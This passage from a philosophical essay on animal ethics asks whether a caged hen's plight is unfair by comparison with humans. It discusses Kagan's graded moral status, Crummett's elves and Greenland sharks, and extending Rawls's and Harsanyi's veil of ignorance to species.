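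He thinks the relevant group is usually the one a person identifies with. If you lived in a small colony on a distant planet, you would care whether the other colonists had become more intelligent, but you would hardly care whether people on Earth had. Chimpanzees don't identify with groups in this way, so ordinary chimpanzees would not become unfortunate by comparison with Superchimps.

Grau (2015), in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, thinks this gives McMahan's opponents most of what they need. McMahan's later book *The Ethics of Killing* accepts comparisons with a person's nation, social class and peer group, and Grau asks why it should exclude species. He proposes a hybrid account on which an individual can be deprived by falling short of its own potential, the norm for its species, or both. The injured Superchimp is deprived relative to its own potential, while a child with the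 same injury is deprived in both ways.

Grau does not find it absurd that ordinary chimpanzees could become unfortunate once outnumbered. He says that if humans became far more intelligent, a child born with today's normal intelligence would suffer a tragic deprivation. That seems right, but the child would also struggle to make friends or follow a conversation. The ordinary chimpanzees live as they did before, so his example doesn't show that comparing badly with the majority is in itself bad for them.

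However, McMahan needs something like Grau's proposal to handle animals. A person isn't unfortunate for lacking wings, because other people lack them too. A hen identifies with nobody, so if identification determines whom she is compared with, she could count as unfortunate because she can't soar like an eagle. We have to choose a comparison for her, and other chickens are the obvious choice.

### Where the hen stands

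These standards disagree about people with cognitive disabilities, but they largely agree about hens.

| Standard | Hen in a good sanctuary | Hen in a cage |
|---|---|---|
| Species norm | Not unfortunate | Unfortunate |
| Individual possibility | Not unfortunate, unless she could have had an enhanced mind | Unfortunate |
| Peak capacity | Not unfortunate | Unfortunate |
| Native potential | Not unfortunate, unless enhancement counts as potential | Unfortunate |

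The caged hen is capable of enjoying walking about, spreading her wings and bathing in dust, but the cage prevents her from doing these things. Her life is much worse than the life her own mind makes possible, so we don't need to compare her with a human being to see that she is unfortunate. McMahan grants that some animals are very badly off even relative to their own capacities, though he doesn't discuss farms.

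A healthy chick is not unfortunate for being immature, any more than a newborn baby is, because her chance to develop has not come yet. But a broiler chicken slaughtered at 35 days, before she is an adult, never gets that chance. On McMahan's preferred account, this is a further misfortune if adult chickens can enjoy more than young ones.

Breeders might one day produce hens with such dull minds that a cage deprives them of almost nothing. The Native Potential Account implies that these hens are not unfortunate, since they would be doing about as well as they could. Grau could say that they are still deprived compared with normal hens. People who feel uneasy about such a breed have some reason to prefer his account, though they might be objecting to the breeder's attitude rather than to the hens' lives.

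### Whether equality includes animals

The sanctuary hen may not be unfortunate, but her well-being is still much lower than the reader's. Under principles of equality, being worse off than others is usually enough to give someone a claim, even if her life is going well by her own standard.

McMahan thinks animals obviously fall outside these principles, and he considers several explanations. Some theories of justice cover only those who can make agreements or contribute to a shared enterprise. McMahan prefers the view that certain psychological capacities, such as rationality and autonomy, give an individual a worth that we must respect and make it our equal. A hen lacks these capacities, but so do some human beings, and he accepts that these humans are outside the scope of equality too. He adds that we must still consider the interests of both as a matter of ordinary beneficence.

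It is unlikely to seem obvious to someone who already finds the hen's life unfair. *A Basis for (Interspecies) Equality* makes the natural reply that humans also differ greatly in their talents. If there is a good reason to treat them as equals anyway, that reason may apply to other species too.

Zuolo (2019), in *Misadventures of Sentience*, doubts the usual suggestion that sentience makes individuals equal. Rawls compared human equality to being inside a circle. Points near the edge are as much inside as points at the centre, and everyone with enough of certain moral capacities could likewise count as an equal, even though some have more of them than others. Alasdair Cochrane thinks that sentience avoids the need for such a threshold, because a creature either has interests or doesn't. Zuolo answers that interests depend on capacities that vary by degree, such as memory and the ability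 to feel pain, so treating everyone who has interests as equal also involves choosing a threshold. But personhood has the same problem, so this doesn't make sentience a worse basis for equality than personhood.

McMahan also leaves out the kind of egalitarian principle that the luck argument relies on. In a footnote, he says that he will ignore principles on which inequality is bad in itself, which Parfit calls telic, and consider only those that Parfit calls deontic. Rejecting animals' claims of justice against us does not refute the telic view.

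### Cheese for mice

If unfairness between species matters, there is an enormous amount of it. Peter Vallentyne pointed out that equality would require us to transfer large amounts of resources from people to animals such as mice. He called this the "Problematic Conclusion". The Uehiro Centre's *If you’re an egalitarian, how come you’re a speciesist?* explains his solution, which is to equalise fortune instead of well-being, with fortune measured relative to an individual's cognitive capacities.

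One way to do this is to take the earlier made-up values for the reader and the hen, and suppose that the reader's capacities would allow a life worth 125 and the hen's a life worth 50.

| | Level of well-being | Highest level possible | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 100 | 125 | 80% |
| Hen in a sanctuary | 40 | 50 | 80% |
| Hen in a cage | 5 | 50 | 10% |

The reader and the sanctuary hen are equally fortunate despite the gap of 60 between them, so equality requires no transfer between them. The caged hen is still far less fortunate than either. Vallentyne's solution therefore removes the claims of contented mice but does little to reduce those of farmed animals.

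The Uehiro Centre post rejects this solution because equality of fortune would mean doing less for people with severe cognitive disabilities, who can reach 80% of what is possible for them at a much lower level of well-being than other people. The post instead accepts the transfers to animals, and says that we have demanding moral obligations because the world is in such a terrible state.

*Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks* (Crummett, 2021) sets out an argument that Kagan gives in *How to Count Animals* (2019) against unitarianism, the view that people and animals have the same moral status. Nearly everyone would be deeply troubled by a society in which men do extremely well and women are only as well off as mice. If mice had the same moral status as people, we should be just as troubled by the actual gap between people and mice, and we might have to leave out expensive cheese for the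 mice, seeds for the birds and carrots for the rabbits. Kagan thinks it would be absurd to accept such transfers.

Crummett replies that unitarians don't have to give cheese to mice, because the worst-off human beings may be worse off than any mouse, and we can usually do much more good for a person. This is a good reply about mice, but it is weaker for hens, because moving a hen from a cage to a sanctuary would help her far more than a piece of cheese helps a mouse.

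Regardless of what we can do in practice, Kagan also finds it "impossible to take seriously" the idea that the gap between mice and people is objectionable in itself. This is an intuition, and we may have picked it up from a society that uses animals freely. Rethink Priorities' *Don’t Balk at Animal-Friendly Results* considers a different line of reasoning that, combined with utilitarianism, probably calls for a massive shift of resources towards animals. It denies that this implication alone is a reason to reject the reasoning.

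### Kagan's grades of moral status

Kagan proposes that moral status comes in degrees and that principles of distribution should take it into account. He prefers this to excluding animals from equality altogether, because he can't see why distribution should matter for people but not for animals. Suppose that everyone ought to have at least a decent life, and that a decent life is worth 60 for a person and 4 for a mouse. A mouse at 5 then has no complaint, while a mouse at 2 does, but it is only 2 below its own baseline rather than 58 below ours.

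Graded status also threatens the luck argument's conclusion that equal interests deserve equal weight. Kagan thinks that if a person and a mouse have equally painful toothaches, the person's matters more. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, suspects that this seems right because we are thinking of what else a toothache spoils for a person, such as work and conversation. To avoid this complication, he suggests a case in which a person out for a stroll and a dog each stub a toe, feel equal pain and immediately forget it. Lloyd finds no reason to think the person's pain matters more. Kagan at first agreed, but later told Lloyd he was inclined to think it did, though less strongly than in the toothache case.

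Kagan bases status mainly on mental capacities, so he has to explain why a person with a severe cognitive disability does not have the status of a dog. He answers partly that status also depends on modal capacities, the ones an individual could have had. A modal person is someone who could have been a person in the philosophical sense, a rational and self-conscious being. Someone who suffered brain damage in the womb came close to being a person, so they have a high status. A dog could have been a person only if the world had been very different, for instance if vets routinely enhanced dogs' minds, so its modal personhood is very weak.

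On Kagan's view, we have a reason to count a hen's interests for less because she could hardly have been a person. The reader had hoped for the opposite, that the thought "I could have been that hen" would give them a reason to care about her more.

### Why it should matter what might have been

It is not obvious why the capacities someone could have had should affect how much they count now. David DeGrazia, whom Lloyd cites, compares this to letting the field goals a football team could have scored affect the final score.

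The best explanation Lloyd can find appeals to luck. It seems wrong that bad luck, such as an accident in the womb, could take away most of a person's moral status. But this explanation works only if bad luck means coming close to something better, and Lloyd doubts that luck in this sense matters to justice. He compares two poor children, one whose parents lost a fortune on the stock market just before the birth and one whose family has been poor for generations. The first child came much closer to being rich, but an egalitarian would want to treat the two alike, because neither is responsible for being poor.

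People may think a near miss is worse because it feels worse. Suppose Bill Gates visits your office and hands out $100 bills while you are out buying coffee. You will probably be more annoyed than if he had never come. But if you don't mind, it is hard to see why missing him by five minutes would be worse for you. A hen whose neighbour goes to a sanctuary doesn't know how close she came, and she has no stronger complaint than a hen at the other end of the shed.

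If Lloyd is right about the two children, the luck argument doesn't need the exchange claim, because a creature can have the kind of bad luck that matters to equality even if it never came close to having a better life. He says he has defended elsewhere the "apparently absurd view" that those born as cows are just as unlucky, in this sense, as human beings born with severe cognitive disabilities. This goes some way towards McTaggart's view of his cat, and an egalitarian may end up accepting it if the only condition for bad luck is being worse off through no fault of one's own.

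Lloyd also finds Kagan's treatment of luck one-sided. If a genetic fluke gave a dog a human mind, Kagan would give it a correspondingly high status. So good luck can raise an individual's status further than bad luck can lower it. Kagan himself calls this asymmetry puzzling.

In *On 'Modal Personism'*, McMahan questions whether the theory covers the people it was meant to protect. He thinks an adult with normal capacities could not have existed without some of the genes that built their brain. If he is right, many people with congenital disabilities could not have been persons, for the same sort of reason that the reader could not have been a hen. But Kagan doubts that a small genetic change would have produced a different individual.

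McMahan also objects to Kagan's original definition of modal persons, which included those who could have been persons but no longer can, and left out those who still might become persons. By that definition, an infant with anencephaly could count as a modal person while a healthy newborn would not. Including potential persons solves this problem, but then a late-term foetus might have a higher status than an adult with a severe disability. A dog would also qualify if a gene treatment could gradually turn it into a person over several years. The definition would then no longer support the idea Kagan set out to explain, that there is something special about being human.

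### Elves and Greenland sharks

Crummett's main objection to Kagan concerns the intuition that made graded status seem necessary. In many fantasy stories, elves have minds much like ours but live for many centuries. By Kagan's standard, they have roughly the same moral status as humans, and a human who dies at eighty is far worse off than an elf. So most principles of equality imply that a society of both should heavily favour the humans. People who enjoy these stories don't think so, and when a story includes such discrimination, they usually see it as a kind of racism.

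An elf philosopher could argue, as Kagan does about mice, that if humans had the same status as elves, the shortness of human lives would be a scandal, and that since nobody thinks it is one, humans must have a lower status. This is clearly a bad argument, and Crummett thinks Kagan's argument about mice is no better.

Crummett also gives a real example, comparing Greenland sharks, which live for an estimated three to five hundred years, with mice, which live for one or two. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that their minds are about equally complex. Hardly anyone would say that the mice's shorter lives give a zookeeper a strong reason to compensate them by improving their enclosure instead of the sharks'.

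His explanation is that we discount inequalities that nature causes. If elves lived longer only because society gave them medicines that it withheld from humans, everybody would object. Americans are troubled by the gap in life expectancy between Black and white people, but much less by the gap between people with good and bad genes, though for all Crummett knows the genetic gap is larger.

This leaves Kagan with a dilemma. If it is reasonable to discount natural inequalities, the gap between people and mice isn't troubling even if they have the same moral status. If it isn't reasonable, our lack of concern about mice may just be a mistake. Neither option gives us a reason to think that moral status comes in degrees.

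Kagan could reply that elves, humans, sharks and mice all have decent lives, so none of them has a complaint. But people's idea of a decent life seems to depend on how long members of a species normally live. If poor elves died at eighty, other elves would think it a terrible deprivation. Since elves and humans have the same status on Kagan's view, they should have the same baseline, and Crummett sees no reason to trust the human judgment over the elvish one.

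### Judging natural inequality

Luck egalitarians have to reject the discount for genetic disadvantages, because people are no more responsible for their genes than for their parents' income. On their view, a gap in lifespan as large as the one between elves and humans would be unfair, whatever caused it. Luck egalitarians who include animals must also accept that it is unfair that a hen can't read.

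Relational egalitarians can accept the discount. Elizabeth Anderson holds that an unequal distribution is objectionable if it causes, embodies or results from an unjust social hierarchy. She would not object merely because people on one isolated planet were better off than people on another. Crummett quotes her on the film *Amadeus*, in which the composer Salieri goes mad with resentment at Mozart's greater talent. Anderson recalls that her teacher Rawls was appalled that the film sympathised with Salieri. She agrees with Rawls that treating another person's natural gifts as an injury to oneself is envious, and that envy gives no one a claim in justice.

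Envy explains less when the complaint is about animals, because the hen doesn't resent the reader's ability to read. The reader thinks the difference is unfair, despite having the advantage. Anderson could still say that nobody has injured the hen by being cleverer than she is. That wouldn't mean the hen doesn't matter, since Anderson (2005), in *Animal Rights and the Values of Nonhuman Life*, says that animals have value in their own right, apart from how they serve human welfare.

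### When people cause the gap

The discount doesn't apply to farming, because people built the cages and chose the breeds. Crummett himself says that an inequality involving animals more plausibly creates strong moral claims when humans caused it.

As before, the cage accounts for 35 of the 95 points between the reader and the caged hen. A luck egalitarian who includes animals will call the whole gap unfair, while someone who ignores natural inequalities will object only to the 35 points. Those points are less than half of the gap, but they are seven-eighths of what this hen could have had in a sanctuary.

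Lifespan shows the same pattern. Nature accounts for most of the difference between a chicken's lifespan and a person's, but a broiler lives only 35 days, about 2% of the five years a chicken can live. Many broilers might not live five years even in a sanctuary because of heart and leg problems, but breeders are responsible for those problems. A broiler is like a human living among elves who naturally live longer and also control the medicine.

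Relational egalitarians have to decide whether a hen can be the victim of an unjust hierarchy. If equality is only about how citizens treat one another, she may be excluded, and the objection to her cage will have to be that it is cruel. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue in *Zoopolis* (2011) that domesticated animals are members of our societies and should count as citizens. If they are right, farming is the kind of relationship relational egalitarians ought to oppose, because farmers control nearly everything in the hen's life for the benefit of others.

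This complaint may hold without the comparison with the reader. If a disaster reduced every human life to the level of the caged hen's, she would no longer be worse off than the reader, but she would still have 5 when she could have had 40, and whoever kept her in the cage would still have to justify it.

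## Whether impartial concern depends on "it could have been me"

People often defend concern for the badly off by saying "it could have been me". A famous thought experiment in political philosophy, which asks people to choose the rules of their society before they find out who they are, seems to rest on the same idea. If the reader could never have been a hen, hens may seem to have no place in this thought experiment, and the reader may seem to have lost a reason to care about them.

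### Choosing without knowing who one is

Rawls asks which principles of justice people would agree to if they did not know their class, their talents or even what they want from life. He calls this restriction the veil of ignorance, and the situation of the people behind it the original position. A man who knows he is rich may argue that taxes for welfare are unjust, and if he knew he was poor he would probably argue the opposite. Behind the veil he can't tailor the principles to suit himself. Chalmers, in *Expanding the Original Position to Animals*, compares him to a child who may cut her birthday cake however she likes but has no say in which slice she gets.

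Rawls thinks that people behind the veil would choose equal basic liberties for everyone and, for economic inequalities, the difference principle. The economist John Harsanyi had already used a similar device to defend a form of utilitarianism. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, traces the device to one paragraph by William Vickrey in 1945 and two pages by Harsanyi in 1953. Harsanyi imagined an observer who compares societies assuming he has an equal chance of occupying each position in them.

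Rawls explains the reasoning with a newcomer who has to decide which of several societies to join. If the newcomer knows his own abilities, he can work out roughly how well he would do in each. If he is unsure of them, he can multiply the welfare of each position by his chance of reaching it and add up the results. Now suppose that he knows nothing about himself and thinks he is equally likely to turn out to be anyone. If a society has n members, with levels of welfare u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ, his prospect in it is:

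Prospect = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) ÷ n

This is the society's average welfare. A newcomer who wants the best prospect for himself and doesn't mind risk will therefore choose the society with the highest average, even if he cares about nobody else.

### One human and six hundred birds

Suppose that we let birds into the calculation, with 600 of them for each human, which is roughly the ratio of births. The human's life is worth 10 and each bird's is worth −2, so the birds' lives are not worth living. A reform would give the birds more space and better health. It would cost the human 2 and benefit each bird by 3. (All these values are invented.)

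As things are: (10 + 600 × −2) ÷ 601 = −1,190 ÷ 601 ≈ −1.98

After the reform: (8 + 600 × 1) ÷ 601 = 608 ÷ 601 ≈ 1.01

Harsanyi's observer would choose the reform even if there were only one bird, because the average would then rise from 4 to 4.5.

But a third possibility is that farmers stop breeding birds altogether. If the human doesn't miss eating chicken, the average is then 10.

| Arrangement | Total welfare | Average welfare | Worst life |
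|---|---|---|---|
| As things are | −1,190 | −1.98 | −2 |
| After the reform | 608 | 1.01 | 1 |
| No birds | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The reason for this result is strange, though many people who object to farming would welcome the result itself. After the reform, the birds' lives are worth living, and they lower the average only because the human's life is better. By the same reasoning, a world with one person at 10 would be better than a world that also had a happy person at 8. Averaging also has the opposite problem. If the human's life were worth −5, adding 600 birds at −2 would raise the average to about −2, even though it would add only misery. Parfit made a similar objection using imaginary hells.

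This problem arises because the observer is certain to be somebody who exists, so he does better if there are fewer mediocre lives he could end up with. We could instead give him an equal chance of being each of the 601 possible individuals, and count never existing as 0. His expected welfare without any birds is then 10 ÷ 601, or about 0.02, and the reform is better. Rawls mentions another version, in which people reason as if they were certain to be in everyone's position. This is rather like having to live all 601 lives in turn, and it also favours the arrangement with the highest total welfare.

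Rawls thought that people behind the veil of ignorance would reject total welfare as a standard, because it can require a population to keep growing however low average welfare falls. He thought they would want to keep the average up.

All these versions imply that the reform is better than the present arrangement. They differ on whether having no birds would be better still. "I could have been anyone" can't settle that, because "anyone" might or might not include birds who never hatch. People have to decide first whether creating a happy bird makes the world better, and then choose the version that fits.

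### Where the equal chances come from

Harsanyi thought his observer's equal chances followed from rationality alone. The essay *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes his claim that the result needs no "additional ethical postulates".

Mongin thinks that this claim combines two steps, one from impartiality to ignorance of one's position and another from ignorance to equal chances, and that neither is logically compelling. Someone who knows nothing about his position might feel that he will probably be human. If he gives this a probability of 90%, his prospect is 8.8 as things are (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × −2) and only 7.3 after the reform (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1), so he will oppose the reform. He will oppose it whenever he thinks his chance of being human is above 60%.

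This observer gives the birds too little weight, since there are 600 of them and only one human. But if he really has no information about how positions are assigned, he has not made a mistake about the facts. Mongin distinguishes impartiality as *not knowing* who one is from impartiality as *treating individuals equally*. Harsanyi's argument would be impressive if it derived the second from the first, but Mongin concludes that it can't.

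Rawls reached a similar verdict on the average principle. He called the observer's chances "merely as-if probabilities", and thought that appealing to them was an indirect way of stipulating the principle they were supposed to support. He also thought that people choosing on behalf of their descendants would not want to gamble on probabilities with no basis in fact, and would protect themselves against the worst positions instead. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed because each built a different moral ideal into his model, rather than over a technical question about decisions under uncertainty.

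So the equal chance of being a bird expresses the idea that a bird's welfare matters as much as anyone else's. It can remind people who accept this idea of what follows from it. But it doesn't independently support the idea, and someone who rejects the idea can reject the equal chance too.

### Adding species to what the veil hides

Donald VanDeVeer proposed in 1979 that the people behind the veil should not know which species they belong to. Animal Ethics, an organisation that campaigns against animal exploitation, uses this version to ask what laws people would want if they might be born as a cow on a factory farm or a deer starving in the wild. Chalmers puts the number of farmed animals at seventy billion and points out that someone behind this veil would be much more likely to become a caged chicken or pig than a human. He concludes that they would choose a vegan society. He answers the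 worry that farm animals would then almost disappear by saying that it is better never to exist than to live as they do now, which may be true of birds at −2 but doesn't apply to birds at 1.

The philosopher Mark Rowlands gave the most careful argument for this extension in *Animal Rights* (1998). He tried to show that Rawls's own reasons for hiding people's class and talents are also reasons for hiding their species and their rationality. In outline:

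1. People choosing principles of justice should not be able to exploit advantages that they did nothing to earn.
2. People did nothing to earn their class or their talents, so the veil should hide these.
3. People also did nothing to earn being rational or being human.
4. So the veil should hide these too.
5. People who did not know whether they would be rational or human would choose principles that protect animals.

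The obvious objection is that only rational beings can choose principles. Rowlands answers that the people who draw up an agreement don't have to be the only ones it protects. Someone who knows he is rational can still ask what he would want done for him if he were not, as people do when they write care instructions in case they develop dementia.

Anyone who accepts the natural lottery argument about talents will find it hard to resist the third step. But Rowlands's opponents could object to the first. The hen did nothing to earn her ability to feel pain, either. If the veil had to hide everything undeserved, it would have to hide sentience too, and people behind it would have to worry about turning out to be carrots. Rowlands can reply that nothing is good or bad for a carrot, so there is nothing to worry about. That seems right, but it is a claim about which properties are *relevant* to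 having a claim, not about desert. Rowlands still needs a different answer for someone who thinks rationality is relevant in the same way, whether or not it is deserved.

### Rawls's own limits

Rawls did not think that justice, as he understood it, covered animals. He held that we owe equal justice to moral persons, who are able to have a conception of their own good and a sense of justice, and wrote that "Those who can give justice are owed justice." He did not quite say that nobody else is owed it, but he thought we are not required to give strict justice to creatures without the capacity for a sense of justice.

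He said that this leaves out a large part of morality. He thought it wrong to be cruel to animals, and said that their capacity for pleasure and pain clearly imposes duties of compassion on us. But he saw no natural way to derive these duties from a contract, and thought a correct account of them would need a theory of the natural order and our place in it.

A tension in Rawls's view helps Rowlands. Rawls rejects the proposal that society should help everyone equally towards the best life they are capable of, partly because people's claims would then depend on their natural abilities, which are morally arbitrary. He says that on his own view the only decisive contingency is whether someone has the capacity for a sense of justice, but he doesn't say why this contingency should be the exception.

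He also says that those who could take part in the agreement "were it not for fortuitous circumstances" are assured of equal justice, which is meant to protect babies, who haven't developed their capacities yet. A defender of the exchange claim might say that the hen is in the same position, since she was born a hen only by bad luck. If origin essentialists are right, the hen could not have taken part under any circumstances, whereas most babies eventually will. So the exchange claim would make a difference to this particular argument for extending the veil to animals.

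Mills avoids relying on "it could have been me" in *Locating Livestock in Rawls’ Basic Structure*. She keeps Rawls's description of the people behind the veil as free and equal moral persons who choose principles for themselves. But the principles they choose apply to a society's basic institutions, and farmed animals live inside those institutions. She argues that nothing prevents us from applying the principles to these animals, even though the animals could not have helped to choose them.

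### Carruthers's objection

In *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of his book *The Animals Issue* (1992), Peter Carruthers gives the fullest case against including animals. One proposal he considers is that some people behind the veil could act as lawyers for animals, as a lawyer might represent a pet dog in a dispute over its owner's will. He objects that these lawyers would have no reason to settle for less than equality with humans, which he thinks is too extreme. He also sees no reason in principle why mountains and ancient buildings shouldn't have lawyers too. And he finds the proposal arbitrary, because the only reason to appoint lawyers for animals is a prior belief that animals matter.

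The other proposal comes from Tom Regan, who argued that if the veil hides people's characters and life plans, it might as well hide their species. Carruthers says that Regan took the veil to be a real possibility, as if disembodied souls might exist without knowing what they were. For Rawls it is only a way of setting aside knowledge that would distort the choice. But Carruthers sees that this doesn't refute Regan's argument, because people who can reason without using what they know about their sex can do the same with their species.

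His main objection is that if we extend the agreement to creatures who can't accept or reject anything, we lose our explanation of where moral ideas come from and why anybody cares about them. He thinks human beings constructed morality so that they could live together, and that evolution gave us a desire to justify our actions to others on terms they could freely accept, because this helped our ancestors survive.

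This may be a good account of how people came to have moral ideas, but people can use an idea for more than its original purpose. People presumably began counting to keep track of things like food and enemies, and mathematicians now use numbers for purposes that never helped anyone survive. Carruthers could reply that mathematics has standards of its own, while morality consists only of what rational agents would agree to. His conclusion about animals would then depend on that theory of morality, and someone who is already sure that a hen's pain matters for her own sake has a reason to doubt the theory.

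Carruthers considers whether animals could have indirect protection because many people care about them, as many people care about old buildings. This might make it wrong to beat a dog in the street, but people upset by factory farming could be told not to think about it. It also doesn't explain why it would be wrong to torture a cat at home, where nobody can see. Carruthers accepts that common sense condemns this because of what is done to the cat. He eventually explains the wrong by what such an act reveals about the torturer's character, which still doesn't give the cat any claim of its own.

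### Is there anyone behind the veil?

Carruthers and Rawls treat the veil as a device, but some defenders of animals go further and claim that it roughly describes reality. Every conscious creature begins to exist without having chosen its circumstances, and they think this is close enough to stepping out from behind a veil, though they don't believe that souls exist before birth. On their view, before birth any of us could have become any sentient being, so we would have wanted those already alive to make sure that no life was terrible. They conclude that now that we are alive, we should do this ourselves.

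The natural reply is that nobody existed before birth who could want anything or turn out to be a chicken, which is also the objection to a lottery of lives. Calling birth *analogous* to leaving the veil doesn't help, because the two differ in the one respect that was supposed to give us a stake in the chicken's life.

Defenders sometimes respond that people often imagine being someone else, so the idea can't be incoherent. But Williams's point about imagining being Napoleon applies here too. Others appeal to unusual views of what a person is. On one such view, each of us exists only for a moment, and a new subject replaces us in the next. That doesn't help the exchange claim, because a momentary human subject had no more chance of being a hen than a lasting one did. On Zuboff's view there is only one subject, but then the reader already is the hen and doesn't need a veil.

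It is also unclear what people waiting behind a real veil would value. Suppose a man says he has considered that he might turn out to be a slave, and would still want slaves to obey their masters because that is the right order of things. Rawls can exclude such a man by stipulating that people behind the veil don't know their own moral outlook and choose out of self-interest. But someone who thinks the veil is real would have to find out what the people behind it are like.

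### Excluding bias without a real possibility

A better defence of the veil is that it is a way of reasoning without bias. Rawls says its purpose is to "make vivid to ourselves" the restrictions that seem reasonable for arguments about justice. Anyone can enter the original position at any time by following these restrictions, for example by not treating their own wealth as a reason to support a tax cut.

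The veil of ignorance resembles the way university examiners mark scripts without seeing the candidates' names, because a name has nothing to do with the quality of an answer. That practice doesn't depend on whether the examiner could have been one of the candidates. Chalmers says that being some *thing* else and being some *one* else are "equally impossible". If the veil required that I could have been someone else, it would fail between humans as well, because nobody could have been born to another person's parents.

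Rawls gives an example showing that arguments from the veil of ignorance depend little on real risk. A slaveholder tells his slaves that slavery produces the highest average happiness in their society. He adds that, behind the veil, he would have chosen to maximise average happiness even at the risk of being a slave himself. Rawls thinks the slaves should answer that people behind the veil would have rejected this principle, not that the slaveholder never took the risk. Nobody has ever chosen anything behind the veil, so the second answer would undermine every principle derived from it. By the same reasoning, a farmer can't dismiss the veil by pointing out that he was never in danger of becoming one of his own hens.

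This defence works, but it relies on a prior judgement about what is relevant. Examiners hide names and not answers because they have already made that judgement, and people likewise have to decide whether species is relevant before they can know whether the veil should hide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* says that the device helps people discover what follows from convictions they already hold, and does not create new obligations. A veil that hides species is therefore a good protection against self-serving excuses for someone who already believes that a creature's suffering matters whatever its species. Anyone who doesn't believe this will see the veil as a trick, and accusing them of bias will not persuade them until they have heard some other reason for thinking that species is irrelevant.

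### Whose tastes should the observer use?

A person who accepts the wider veil still has to work out how good or bad each life behind it would be. In a 1955 footnote that Mongin quotes, Harsanyi says the observer should judge each position by the attitudes and tastes of the individual in it. Otherwise the observer would learn only how much he himself would dislike it.

To do this, he has to rank combinations of a life and a personality. Economists call such rankings extended preferences. In Amartya Sen's example, someone must decide whether it is worse to eat pork as a devout Muslim or to eat beef as a devout Hindu. The reader has to decide whether it is worse to be a hen who can't bathe in dust or a person who can't see their friends.

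Rawls doubted that such a ranking makes sense. In an ordinary gamble, one person with one set of aims evaluates all the outcomes. Here each outcome comes with different aims, and it is unclear whether the observer should judge another way of life by his own aims or by those of the person who lives it. Rawls thought that only "bare-persons", who have no aims of their own and are equally ready to take on anybody else's, could reason in Harsanyi's way. Others asked who would be making the judgment if the observer took on another individual's state of mind. Mongin thinks Harsanyi can avoid this second problem because the observer only has to use psychology to work out what he would want under the influences that shape the other individual's wants, without becoming that individual. But a hen's wants are shaped partly by having a hen's brain, and it is doubtful whether the observer could have one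 and still be himself.

Observers may also disagree. If one values the birds' lives at −2 and another values them at 2, they will get different averages from the same facts. Harsanyi thought that people who fully understood the causes of everyone's preferences would all have the same extended preferences. Mongin answers with a reworked fable by La Fontaine, in which a rich, anxious banker and a poor, cheerful shoemaker each prefer the other's life, though both may understand the two lives perfectly.

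Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, argues that such preferences can't give us a way to compare one individual's well-being with another's. He had also rejected, in a 1993 article, the argument that everyone must share them. The banker's upbringing may cause him to envy the shoemaker, and if we add that upbringing to the description of the lives he is comparing, it will still influence how he compares them. Hilary Greaves and Harvey Lederman raise another difficulty in *Aggregating extended preferences*. If people's extended preferences differ, we have to combine them into one ranking, and Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can satisfy a short list of seemingly reasonable conditions. They recommend giving up Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal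 Comparisons*, keeps the general approach but substantially revises Harsanyi's version of it.

The hen has little influence on the result under any of these solutions, because she has no preferences about whether to be a hen or a human. Every ranking combined would be a human's, including the ranking of her own life. This is a serious problem for people who think that well-being consists only in getting what one prefers, but less serious for those who think that pain is bad for whoever feels it. The latter don't have to ask whether anyone would rather be the hen, though they still have to find out how much pain she is in, which is difficult.

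### Three routes that do not mention luck

Several philosophers have argued for impartiality without a veil of ignorance. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick claimed that the good of one individual is no more important than the good of any other "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". He meant that when we consider good things simply as good, it makes no difference who has them. He thought a reasonable person would find this self-evident, and he applied the principle to every being capable of pleasure and pain.

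Nagel argued for something similar by considering how we think when other people hurt us. If a stranger stands on your foot, you want him to move, and you also think your pain gives him a reason to. But if pain gives people a reason because of what it is like, then anybody's pain does. In *The View from Nowhere*, Nagel says that we can detach a pain in thought from the fact that it is ours "without losing any of its dreadfulness". This argument asks you to imagine being a victim, but only of something that could happen to you. It doesn't require that you could have been the person whose foot you are standing on, or the hen whose cage you are paying for.

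An egoist could say that his pain gives a reason only to him, but then he would have to accept that a stranger standing on his foot has no reason to move, however much it hurts. Few people can believe this when the foot is their own. It is easier to believe that human pain gives everyone a reason and that a hen's pain doesn't. Peter Singer challenges that view with his principle of equal consideration of interests. In *Practical Ethics* (1979) he wrote that "an interest is an interest, whoever's interest it may be". A slap that would make a baby cry may hardly hurt a horse, but there must be some harder blow, perhaps with a heavy stick, that would hurt the horse as much. Singer sees no reason why the horse's pain should then matter less.

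Equal consideration can lead to unequal treatment. In another of Singer's examples, a doctor has two doses of morphine for two earthquake victims. One is in agony with a crushed leg, and the other is in slight pain from a gash in the thigh. A single dose would do little for the crushed leg, so Singer would give both doses to that person. He doesn't ask whether either victim deserved their injuries, or whether the doctor could have been one of them.

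These routes support step 6 of the luck argument without steps 3, 4 or 5. Each depends on a judgment that a person could reject, such as that pain is bad whoever feels it. The luck argument also depends on such a judgment, and it needs several other premises.

### Whether Hare needs the exchange claim

R. M. Hare's argument comes closest in this group to "it could have been me". He held that a moral judgment is a prescription that applies to every case of the same kind, whoever is involved. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963) he imagines that A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law allows creditors to imprison debtors. B would like to imprison A. But if he says that he *ought* to, he has to agree that C ought to imprison him, and he can't bring himself to accept that. Hare adds that C doesn't have to exist, because B still has to say what should happen in a hypothetical case in which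 he is the debtor.

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare made the test more demanding. I have to imagine being in exactly the other's position, with their preferences instead of my own. He argued that if I really know how strongly somebody wants something not to happen to them, I will want just as strongly for it not to happen to me if I am ever in their place. I then have to weigh these wants together with my own, and the result is a form of utilitarianism.

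B could easily have been a debtor, but the reader could not have been in exactly the hen's position, since that would include being a hen. On a common theory of conditionals, any "if" statement about something impossible is trivially true. "If I were that hen, I would want to get out of the cage" would then be true, but so would "if I were that hen, I would want to stay in it". And a person who knows that he will never be a hen can consistently prescribe cages for all hens without any harm to himself.

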